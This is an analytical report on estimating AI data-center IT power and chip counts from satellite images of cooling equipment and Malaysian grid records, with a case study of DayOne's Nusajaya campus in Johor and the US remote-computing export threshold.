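To turn a count of cooling units into megawatts, Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and looked for measurable features that predict how much heat each can release. It uses the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Cooling towers and air-cooled chillers have separate models, because a tower can release much more heat through a fan of the same size. The resulting capacity per unit goes into two formulas:

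IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from sources other than the IT equipment, such as power supplies and lights. The cooling system has to handle somewhat more than the IT power but less than the power of the whole facility, so the overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

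One building at Google's Omaha campus has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives 210.5 MW of cooling for the building, or about 30 MW per tower. This is within 1% of the figure derived from a permit document, which lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat, so the listed flow is equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW.

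The match is impressive, but it only tests the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's default peak PUE for Google is 1.2, so the first formula should give between 175 and 210 MW of IT power for the building. The Omaha entry lists 79 MW for each building, less than half as much. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips later, and Epoch AI presumably had other evidence for the lower figure. Someone with only the image and the formulas would have overestimated the computers' power by a factor of at least 2.2.

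### How large the errors are

The specifications leave a lot of room for error. The same machine can release more or less heat depending on air temperature, water temperature, and fan speed, and an analyst can't measure fan speed from a still image. Epoch AI finds that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's prediction, though it has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

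The range of 77% to 118% probably slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors at first, and some of the reference values are themselves estimates. More cautiously, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means roughly 71 to 140 MW.

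Errors at different sites partly cancel in a regional total, but only if they have different causes. If Johor had ten equally large campuses and Epoch AI's errors at them were independent, an error of a factor of 1.4 at each would shrink to about 1.1 for the total. But if the errors all came from a wrong assumption about how cooling towers perform in humid air, the total would be as wrong as each estimate. A small bias shared by every tropical site could therefore matter more to a regional count of computing capacity than a large mistake at one campus.

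The worst published mistake came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. It later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. The error was easy to catch because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar error that produced an estimate of 120 MW for a 60 MW building in Johor might well go unnoticed.

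Analysts can reduce the risk by comparing several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building at Abilene, based on cooling equipment, chip numbers, direct reports and other evidence. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The published capacity of 300 MW is within that range, but a range that wide would also have included many other values.

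Analysts can also check a site's power supply by comparing the sizes of its substations. At Colossus, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. A second looked about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's later figures agreed. By then the first substation was supplying 142 MW of the contracted 150 MW, and an older substation supplied the other 8 MW. This method only works if the capacity of at least one nearby substation is known, and it measures how much power the grid can deliver to the site, which can be far more than the computers use.

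### Thermal images and drones

An infrared camera records heat, so it can help show whether installed cooling equipment is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight over Nebius Group's campus in Vineland, New Jersey, on 9 March 2026. Industry trackers had listed a 50 MW building there as operational since October 2025. The drone's ordinary camera showed a full set of cooling units on the roof, and its thermal camera showed that they were uniformly cold. SynMax sells such flights and so benefits from surprising findings. A hall with only a few running servers might also look much the same in cool weather. Even so, this is good evidence that the building was not working near capacity. An analyst who only counted the cooling units would have assumed that all its computing was running five months too early.

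Drones can also photograph a building from the side and from close up, which helps identify its cooling. Epoch AI used drone images at Nusajaya, so this is possible in Johor. But a drone needs access to the airspace, which a government can refuse, while anyone can order a satellite image without the country's permission.

Thermal satellites avoid the airspace problem but produce much coarser images. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite, which has 3.5-meter pixels, on 30 March 2026. *Energy Mapping of Existing Building Stock in Cambridge using Energy Performance Certificates* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that, for thermal images of college buildings in England, pixels of 1 meter or less were needed to identify unusual heat properly, while pixels of 1 to 6 meters were enough to detect hot areas of a building's surface. HotSat-2 should therefore be able to show that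 one part of a roof is hot, but not which of the fans on it are running.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026) advertises that the company can detect when a data center goes live, days or weeks before any announcement, and check whether its heat fits the operator's claimed capacity. SatVu had no satellite in orbit at the time. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, SatVu's example image of a cryptocurrency mine in Texas came from HotSat-1, before that satellite's camera failed. SatVu's article includes no test against known sites. Thermal images could plausibly show that a big site has started up, but using its heat to tell whether it uses 80 MW or 60 MW would be much harder, especially if it has cooling towers, which carry away much of the heat as water vapor.

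Repeated thermal images might also help separate data centers from other buildings. Scher and Thiergart point out that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly. Offices and shops warm up and cool down with their opening hours.

Satellites can also detect some data centers by their exhaust. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA instrument to measure pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site. This method doesn't help in Johor or Batam because the instrument covers the United States, and because a campus that runs on grid power burns fuel on site only when it tests or needs its backup generators.

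### Automated searches and small sites

Software could search whole regions for data centers, an idea that is at least a decade old. Buskirk (2016) trained classifiers on images from the American Landsat satellites for a thesis, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, describes a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier identified every data center above 10 MW in the available sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

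Software that searches a region for data centers must find them and also reject nearly all other buildings. If a region has 10,000 large buildings, of which 50 are data centers, a classifier that finds all 50 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would return about 150 candidates, and two-thirds of them would be false alarms. A person could check 150 buildings by hand, so the tool would still be useful, but a flag alone would be weak evidence.

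The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection mostly conceptual so far, because it needs large amounts of training imagery and data centers resemble other industrial buildings. It doubts that even a person can reliably find large data centers without knowing roughly where to look. As an example of how much imagery detection research can involve, Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, assembled more than 1.3 million image tiles at about 15 cm per pixel to study the detection of brick kilns in five regions of South and Central Asia.

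Small sites are hard to identify because they need no unusual equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the cooling needed at three sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and typically has large cooling towers or a big chiller plant, although the building could fit on about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that its 10 MW limit rests on Clymer's analysis alone and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

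The US limit on remote computing without a license is roughly 760 high-end chips. By the study's conversion, these need less than 1 MW, well below what satellites can reliably find. A Chinese company could exceed the limit by renting computing in a building that looks like a hotel from above, or in one room of a large campus. Satellite images are much better suited to finding the campuses that matter most for training large models than to enforcing the limit.

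### Johor, Batam and Singapore from above

Most published examples come from the United States, and conditions near the equator differ in several ways, starting with cloud. If Sentinel-2 passes over every five days and four passes in five are too cloudy to use, an analyst gets one clear image every 25 days on average. That is enough to date a roof to the nearest month or two, but a run of bad weather can hide a whole stage of construction. Cloud also delays the sharp commercial images needed to count fans, and it blocks thermal infrared, despite SatVu's promise of monitoring "regardless of weather". Radar satellites can see through cloud, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests further research on radar. It could probably help date large structures, but it would be a poor way to count fans.

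Humid air takes up less water, so the same cooling tower generally releases less heat in Johor than in a drier climate. An analyst who uses a capacity figure for milder conditions will overestimate the IT power of a Johor site. The effect may be modest, because designers in Nebraska also have to plan for hot, humid summer days, but the published tests don't show how large it is. Water vapor is probably a weaker clue in Johor too, because it condenses more readily in the cold. Epoch AI saw it in Inner Mongolia in early March.

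Johor's shortage of water probably also pushes new projects toward air-cooled chillers, whose small fans are harder to count. Some campuses will use both kinds of cooling. w.media's *Empyrion Digital launches 200MW data center in Johor* reports that Empyrion is aiming for a PUE below 1.3 with liquid cooling and below 1.4 with air cooling. DayOne's first data center in Singapore will also combine air and liquid cooling and is expected to have fuel cells on site, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *DayOne breaks ground on first Singapore data center*. An analyst would have to measure each type of cooling there separately, and the grid connection would not show the power available from the fuel cells.

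Singapore has little land, so operators often stack data halls on several floors, which makes roof area a poor guide to total floor space. Counting cooling units still works if they are all on the roof, because they have to serve every floor. If some are on balconies or lower floors, they won't be visible in an image taken from directly overhead, and the estimate will be too low. Images taken at an angle can help, and the length of a building's shadow gives its height.

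A company can also put servers into an existing warehouse. There would be no land clearing or new roof to help date the project, and the loading bays would still suggest an ordinary warehouse. A large conversion should be visible because the new cooling equipment, generators and power connection need space on or around the building. Colossus, for example, occupies a former appliance factory, and its cooling equipment and gas turbines are clearly visible. A conversion of 2 or 3 MW, however, could easily be missed.

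### Why cooling does not reveal the chips or the tenant

Cooling capacity shows how much computing an operator has prepared for, but the chips may arrive later or never. At Horinger, Epoch AI multiplied the buildings' chip capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district, a figure it could not have got from an image. The Federation of American Scientists points out that images taken during construction may show how many rows of racks a hall has room for. These images, too, show only what the builder planned.

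Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is difficult to determine from them the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. These positions are compatible, because an estimate with a 40% error can still distinguish a 20 MW campus from a 200 MW one, but it cannot show that a few thousand chips are missing from a site that should hold 100,000.

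No one has proposed a way to identify the tenant from cooling equipment, which removes the same heat whoever the customer is.

Satellite images give slightly more direct evidence of whether someone has shipped chips on to China. If a company imported enough chips to fill a Johor campus and the cooling units there stayed cold for months, investigators would have reason to ask where the chips were. They would first have to rule out ordinary delays, since the data center with the cold roof at Vineland was apparently just behind schedule.

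## From electrical capacity to numbers of chips

Analysts can estimate how many chips a site could run by dividing its estimated IT power by the power each chip needs. The power per chip depends on the model, which satellite images don't show. The model is hardest to guess at sites where the chips' owner is unknown, such as DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, the fifth-largest by IT power of the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers.

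### The chip formula

A chip accounts for more electricity than its own rating suggests, because its server contains other parts and the building contains other machines. Epoch AI corrects for both:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power draw the maker specifies for one AI chip. MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a bank's chart of the industry, gives 400 watts for Nvidia's older A100 and 700 watts for both the H100 and the H200.

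Server overhead is the power of a whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. Nvidia rates its DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, at up to 10.2 kilowatts. That is 1,275 watts per chip, so the overhead is about 1.82.

IT overhead is the site's IT power divided by the power of its AI servers. It accounts for equipment such as separate network switches. Epoch AI uses an IT overhead of 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and the reference design for Nvidia's 72-chip rack. For servers with other companies' chips, Epoch AI replaces the two overheads with a single factor of 1.74, which also comes from the Nvidia rack.

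One H100 therefore needs about 700 × 1.82 × 1.14 = 1,450 watts of IT power, and 1 MW can support about 690 of them. Rougher estimates are close to this. *Energy Is All You Need*, a personal web page, gives over 4,200 MW for 3 million Nvidia chips, or 1,400 watts each. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter power* multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to get its share of facility power. At a peak PUE between 1.25 and 1.4, the H100 figures imply a multiple of 2.6 to 2.9, so using 2.5 would give 4–16% more chips for the same building. An operator confident that its servers will never all peak together could also install somewhat more chips than the formula allows. These errors are all small compared with the effect of guessing the wrong chip.

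To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts chip counts to H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips by each one's peak rate of 8-bit operations and dividing by the H100's rate, 1,979 trillion per second. Two easy mistakes can each throw the result off by a factor of two. The first is using the rate Nvidia usually advertises, which is double the rate that applies to most work because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the multiplications. The second is miscounting GB200s. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, but people in the industry who talk about 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s rather than 100,000.

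H100-equivalents also do not fully capture what a chip can do, because they compare chips only by peak operations. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit and warns of this limitation. For example, an H200 counts as exactly one H100, although it has much more memory and can answer users' questions faster with a large model.

### Guessing the type of chip

Epoch AI sometimes knows which chips a site has, but more often it infers them from who owns the chips and when the site opened. To do this, it uses its own estimates of which company bought which chips and assumes that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. For a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s.

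Computing per megawatt depends heavily on who owns the data center. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimates, or about 790 per megawatt. Oracle's part of the Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, has less power (824 MW) but more computing, with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,240 per megawatt. Amazon deploys many of its own Trainium chips, while Oracle relies on Nvidia. Someone who mistook Amazon's halls for Oracle's would overestimate their computing by more than 50%, even with a perfect measurement of the power.

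If the owner is unknown, the analyst has to infer the chip type from what was selling at the time. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that Nvidia's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue and that the H100's share had dropped below 10%. A large hall that opened in 2026 is therefore more likely to contain B300s than H100s. These are worldwide figures, though, and a single campus may have only one or two big tenants. One of them could have moved in servers it bought two years earlier.

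### DayOne Nusajaya

The record in Epoch AI's entry for the campus has three stages:

| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Added power | H100-equivalents per added MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 50 MW | 34,000 | 50 MW | 680 |
| 22 January 2026 | 240 MW | 282,000 | 190 MW | about 1,300 |
| 2 October 2026 | 473 MW | 584,000 | 233 MW | about 1,300 |

Builders began clearing the land in June 2023. Epoch AI took the opening date of the first two buildings from the earliest archived copy of a web page, so they may have opened sooner. The 50 MW figure for these buildings comes from DayOne, which reported 120 MW in operation across Johor. Dividing 50 MW by 1,450 watts per H100 gives about 34,500 H100s, which matches Epoch AI's first figure for computing capacity almost exactly.

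Buildings 3 to 6 looked complete in January 2026. Later that month, DayOne reported 390 MW "in service" in Johor, but that figure includes its Kempas campus and the three older buildings at Nusajaya that Epoch AI leaves out. An analyst who assigned all 390 MW to the newer buildings would have overestimated their power by more than 60%.

The computing per added megawatt nearly doubles between the first stage and the second because Epoch AI assumes that the later halls have B300s, which perform far more operations for the same electricity. Nobody has published a count of these chips, so the rise is a reasonable inference from the halls' opening dates.

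The October figure is even less reliable because it includes a forecast for buildings 7 to 10, which were unfinished when Epoch AI last observed them on 5 April 2026. These four buildings make up 302,000 of the 584,000 H100-equivalents. If they are as late as the New Jersey data center whose cooling units were cold five months after its supposed opening, the campus may still have had only about 282,000 H100-equivalents in early December.

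Epoch AI doesn't mention any allowance for empty racks at Nusajaya either. The 76% occupancy it applied at Huawei's Horinger campus would reduce Nusajaya's total to about 444,000. Johor's vacancy rate of 0.7% doesn't mean the racks are full, because a tenant can lease a hall long before filling it with servers.

The entry also gives a capital cost of $17.9 billion, of which about $12 billion would be for servers and networking. Epoch AI calculates cost from IT power at the same rate whatever the hardware, so the figure is not a separate check on the number of chips.

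### Nusajaya with other chips

If all 473 MW powered H100s, the campus would have about 326,000 H100-equivalents, 56% of the published estimate. H200s would give the same result, since they have the same rated power and peak 8-bit rate. These two are the most plausible older chips because the market mostly offered them while the first buildings were going up.

An A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a little under a third of the H100's rate. With the same overheads as for the H100, the campus could power about 570,000 A100s, with the combined performance of only 180,000 H100s. A100s would also be an odd choice for new halls, because Nvidia introduced them in 2020.

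The choice of chip model affects the estimated amount of computing more than the number of physical chips. A B300 is worth about 2.3 to 2.5 H100s at 8-bit work, depending on the type of server, so Epoch AI's 584,000 H100-equivalents would be roughly 250,000 to 280,000 B300s. If the same electrical capacity powered only H100s, there would be more chips but much less computing.

The Horinger campus offers a rough guide for Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI estimates that its Huawei Ascend chips provide 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW, or about 476 per megawatt. At that rate, Nusajaya would have 225,000. But the Horinger figure already includes the discount for empty racks, and if its 170 MW includes power reserved for those racks, Nusajaya would have closer to 296,000 with full halls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of that of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the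 world's largest AI data center, although Horinger has about 18% as much IT power.

Huawei chips on this scale are unlikely in Johor. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output, and China itself is short of AI chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. A Chinese company that went to the trouble of renting in Malaysia would probably want Nvidia hardware.

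Ordinary cloud servers are a more realistic possibility. If they used half the power, the AI computing would fall by half, to 292,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI treats all the newer buildings as AI halls, but a hall that can support AI racks can also hold email servers, though that would waste expensive cooling.

SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* argues that ordinary cloud computing can't explain Malaysia's data-center boom. The research firm counted about 3 GW of IT capacity being built there within a few years, as much as Meta had for all its services worldwide at the start of 2024, and concluded that only AI could use so much in one place. This is a strong argument that AI accounts for much of the national total, but it doesn't show how a particular campus divides its space. A Johor operator could well rent one building to an AI company and the next to an online shop.

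| Assumption about the 473 MW | H100-equivalents | Share of Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in the first two buildings, then B300s (Epoch AI) | 584,000 | 100% |
| H100s or H200s throughout | 326,000 | 56% |
| A100s throughout | 180,000 | 31% |
| Huawei Ascend chips, at Horinger's ratio | 225,000–296,000 | 39–51% |
| Epoch AI's mix, but half the power for ordinary servers | 292,000 | 50% |

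An error of a factor of 1.4 in the IT power alone would put Nusajaya anywhere between about 417,000 and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Uncertainty about the hardware can change the estimate more, mostly downward, because Epoch AI has already assumed nearly the best chips on sale. The figure of 584,000 is therefore best read as close to the most that 473 MW could support in October 2026, and 300,000 is quite possible.

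Inferring who bought the chips from an estimate of computing also risks circular reasoning. If a Chinese company owned all the chips, its supplier would have needed a US license to sell it B300s, so older chips might be more likely than Epoch AI assumes. A large estimate that relies on a guess about the type of chip is therefore not evidence of who the buyer was.

### The US threshold in chips and megawatts

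Converting the US threshold of 12,000,000 TPP into a number of chips requires the TPP of each model. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips in January 2025, which is also about 15,800 each. The H200 has the same TPP, consistent with BIS (2026), which places it under a limit of 21,000.

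The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, which need 1.1 MW of IT power at 1,450 watts each. They would make up about 0.13% of Nusajaya's estimated computing.

With newer chips, a tenant reaches the threshold with less hardware. Nvidia rates the B200 at 4,500 to 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, depending on the server, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 to 40,000. At that rating, 300 to 333 chips reach the threshold. Epoch AI's figures for the first two buildings at Oracle's Batam site imply about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so those chips would need roughly 0.6 MW. Five 72-chip racks would exceed the threshold.

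The B300's TPP is higher than the figure calculated from its 8-bit rate, because the export rules use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP and Nvidia designed the B300 to be especially fast at 4-bit operations. It performs roughly 13,000 to 15,000 trillion of them per second, for a TPP of 52,000 to 60,000. A tenant would reach the threshold with 200 to 230 B300s and about 0.4 MW. If Nusajaya's later halls do contain B300s, the campus holds over 1,000 times the threshold rather than 770 times.

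| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | IT power they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | about 760 | 1.1 MW |
| B200 | 36,000–40,000 | 300–333 | about 0.6 MW |
| B300 | 52,000–60,000 | 200–230 | about 0.4 MW |

A tenant's chips can far exceed the threshold and still use only a small share of a campus's power. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that a Singaporean subsidiary of TikTok's parent company used chips at a Norwegian data center run by the British company Nscale. Two thousand B200s have a total TPP of at least 72 million, six times the new threshold, and need about 4 MW, which would be less than 1% of the IT power at Nusajaya. The subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet the public learned of the arrangement from a company filing, and satellite images of the building could not have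 shown it.

### The smallest cluster that images can reveal

The practical detection limit for a stand-alone site seems to be about 10 MW, because the one published classifier missed every data center in its sample below that size. A 10 MW site could run about 6,900 H100s, or newer chips equivalent to about 13,000 H100s. So even the smallest AI data center that software can reliably detect could hold roughly 9 to 17 times the threshold. An analyst with a tip and a sharp image can detect smaller sites, but probably not ones as small as 1 MW.

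On a large campus, the smallest unit an analyst can measure is usually a building or a section with its own cooling. The first two buildings at Nusajaya average 25 MW each, and the first two on Batam about 16 MW. If estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4, a building estimated at 25 MW could be anywhere from 18 to 35 MW. The 17 MW difference is enough for 15 separate tenancies at the threshold with H100s, or nearly 30 with B200s.

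About 110 Chinese tenants, each with a cluster just under 12,000,000 TPP, could together match the 8-bit computing power of Oracle's entire Batam site, which has an estimated 84,000 H100-equivalents. If the clusters were in separate, unlinked data centers, their operators might not need a license for any of them. Each tenant would need only about 0.6 MW if it used B200s, and the tenants could be spread over dozens of buildings that nobody would have a reason to photograph.

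Regional totals don't help to find a tenancy of 760 H100s. Cushman & Wakefield's and JLL's counts of Johor's operating capacity in 2026 differ by 260 MW, which could supply more than 200 tenancies of that size.

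## What electricity and grid connection records show

Electricity meters measure how much power a data center uses, whereas satellite images show only its capacity. Meter readings for individual sites in Malaysia are private, but Tenaga Nasional, Peninsular Malaysia's electricity utility, discloses totals for all the data centers it supplies. These totals are much smaller than the contracts and construction announcements suggest.

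### From application to meter

A developer that wants to build a large data center in Johor must satisfy both the government and Tenaga. In spring 2026 the trade ministry was reviewing 16 applications for new hyperscale (very large) data centers, according to The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). Operators must now also show they have access to their own power and water supplies before they can connect to the grid, according to the research firm BMI, cited in Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026).

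The most informative document is the electricity supply agreement, in which Tenaga commits to a maximum amount of power. w.media's *TM Nxera secures 280MW power from TNB for Johor data center* (2026) describes an agreement with a joint venture between Telekom Malaysia and Singtel's data-center arm. The agreement reserves 280 MW for a campus with a planned capacity of more than 200 MW. If the 200 MW is IT power, the ratio of reserved power to IT power is at most 1.4, which fits the range of peak PUE expected near the equator. Supply agreements therefore seem to cover power for the whole facility, not just IT power.

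RHB's *TNB robust DC demand*, the bank's note on a meeting with Tenaga's management, reports that all the data centers have "take-or-pay" terms for their first five years, so they pay for an agreed amount even if they use less. Operators therefore have a reason not to reserve too much, which makes a signed agreement much better evidence of intent to build than an application.

Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* reports that the Energy Commission, Malaysia's electricity and gas regulator, is concerned that some operators' shorter commitments could make it harder to recover the cost of new power plants and grid equipment. RHB, by contrast, expects the five-year terms to let Tenaga recoup all its capital spending. Both could be right if RHB means the cost of connecting the sites, because a power plant takes decades to pay for itself. An operator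 might want a short commitment because its tenants could lose access to US chips, but ordinary caution about a fast-changing industry would explain it equally well.

The Star's *CRESS green energy commitments reach 1.3GW* (2025) reports that DayOne signed a 21-year contract with Tenaga in June 2025 for up to 500 MW of renewable power. The first 200 MW is for DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas campuses in Johor, which already had supply agreements. The renewable power probably reaches them through the same grid connections, so adding the renewable contract to the supply agreements would count some of the electricity twice.

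Once the agreement is signed, someone has to build the substation and the lines to it. Tenaga had delivered 33 projects under its fast-track scheme by March 2026, according to The Star's *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026). The Star's *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid* (2026) reports that in October Tenaga promised to connect approved data centers within a year. BMI still expects grid connections to be a bigger bottleneck than power plants, since major grid projects typically take five to ten years. Tenaga also offers data centers dual supply, according to Bernama's *TNB Eyes 5,000 MW By 2035 To Support Malaysia’s Data Centre Expansion*, so adding up the two lines could count the same power twice, as with DayOne's "2 x 511" MVA request on Batam.

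Tenaga then energizes the connection, meaning that it switches on the supply, and the meter starts counting.

| Stage | Who holds the record | What the public can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Trade ministry, Tenaga, developer | Number of projects and total MW |
| Supply agreement | Tenaga, operator | National total, and some contracts that companies announce |
| Substation construction | Tenaga, operator, contractors | Progress visible in satellite images |
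| Energizing | Tenaga, operator | Number of completed projects and their total MW |
| Metered use | Tenaga, operator | One total for all data centers; their share of consumption, from the Energy Commission |

Tenaga's customer is normally the operator, so even someone with access to all these records might not find the tenant's name in them.

### Why data centers draw so much less than they reserve

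By July 2026 Tenaga had agreed to supply 59 data-center projects with a combined 8.3 GW, according to RHB. It had completed the connections for 36 of them, with a maximum demand of 4.5 GW. But all the data centers together drew 1,054 MW in March, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*. That is 23% of the completed capacity and 13% of the contracted capacity.

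Far more power is planned. A senior Tenaga officer quoted in Bernama's *TNB* counted 79 planned projects with about 25.6 GW, more than the whole system's record demand of 21,469 MW, set on 23 April 2026. Most of these projects will probably never be built at the size requested. A developer can ask for power at three sites and build on one, or two developers can apply in the hope of winning the same tenant. Nobody seems to have published a count of such duplicates in Malaysia. Focus Malaysia puts the capacity under discussion at 10 GW, so the size of the queue depends on how serious a project must be to count.

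Forecasters and analysts also treat these plans with caution. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Aurora Energy Research, 2026) delays Malaysia's high-growth scenario by ten years to make it more realistic. Analysts see getting enough additional electricity as one of the main challenges for the Malaysian company YTL Power, which wants to expand to 2.4 GW (Ahmad Tarmizi, 2026, *YTL Power berdepan cabaran bekalan elektrik bagi perluasan pusat data*).

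The gap between completed power capacity and power drawn is more relevant to counting chips. The history below combines figures from Focus Malaysia and *Powering Malaysia's Next Infrastructure Supercycle*, a brokerage report by Teh (2026).

| Date | Completed projects | Their maximum demand | Power drawn | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 18 | 1,935 MW | 405 MW | 21% |
| September 2025 | 29 | 3,800 MW | 710 MW | 19% |
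| December 2025 | 35 | about 4,500 MW | 850 MW | 19% |
| March 2026 | 36 | about 4,500 MW | 1,054 MW | 23% |

Secondhand figures for June 2025 disagree. Teh gives 603 MW, while Focus Malaysia's *Data centres power up Malaysia’s electricity demand outlook into 2026* gives 503 MW. One is probably a typing error, and 603 MW fits better with the steady growth before and after it.

Definitions explain part of the gap. In Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026*, the energy ministry describes the 4.5 GW as "planned supply capacity". A campus with a 300 MW agreement can count as completed when its first building opens, even if the other buildings have only their foundations. The 4.5 GW is therefore best treated as an upper limit on connected power.

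Teh also estimates that data centers typically take 12 to 18 months after construction to build up their electrical load, and expects demand to rise as operators fill the racks with servers. This delay explains much of the low power use, because 2,600 MW of the completed capacity was added in 2025 alone. If those new sites drew no power in December 2025, the older ones were using 44% of their maximum demand. Epoch AI considers 60–80% typical for large AI data centers, so some of the older sites probably had empty halls, unfinished phases or contracts for more power than they needed yet.

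Even Tenaga has overestimated how quickly data centers would use their connected capacity. In late 2024 its management expected them to use 60–70% of it by the end of the year, according to The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024). They were using about 21% at the end of the year.

Most of the servers that would account for 3.4 GW of the 4.5 GW had probably never arrived. A low national figure is therefore not evidence that chips have been smuggled to China.

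### National shares and forecasts

Malaysia's Energy Commission publishes data centers' share of electricity use. AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reports that the commission's chief executive said in September 2026 that the share had averaged 7% so far that year and reached a record 9.3% in the second week of August. Eco-Business' *Data centres and prolonged heat are pushing Malaysia’s power demand higher* gives the August peak as 9.28%.

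Tenaga delivers about 138,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, which averages 15,750 MW over the year's 8,760 hours. A 7% share is therefore about 1,100 MW, and a 9.28% share is about 1,460 MW. *Lonjakan pusat data dorong pelaburan solar RM93 bilion* (Ahmad Tarmizi, 2026) separately projects that the peninsula's data centers will use 10,544 GWh in 2026, or 1,204 MW on average. These figures fit well with the March reading of 1,054 MW, since the load was growing.

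More servers were probably running in August than in the spring. The chief executive blamed the August record on hot weather, which makes cooling systems work harder, but that can't be the main reason the data centers' share rose by a third. At a PUE of 1.35, cooling and other overheads use 0.35 MW for every megawatt of computing, and they would have to use about 0.8 MW for heat alone to raise a data center's consumption by a third. Homes and offices also use more air-conditioning in a heat wave, which would tend to hold the data centers' share down.

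The forecasts cover different areas and years, and it is easy to mix them up:

| Figure | Area and period | Rough average power |
|---|---|---|
| 7% of consumption | Malaysia, 2026 to early September | 1.1 GW |
| 9.28% of consumption | Malaysia, one week in August 2026 | 1.5 GW |
| 11% of demand | Malaysia, 2027 forecast | 1.7–2.5 GW |
| 30,000 GWh a year | New data centers in Johor, by 2031 | 3.4 GW |
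| 73,274 GWh a year | Data centers on the peninsula, by 2035 | 8.4 GW |

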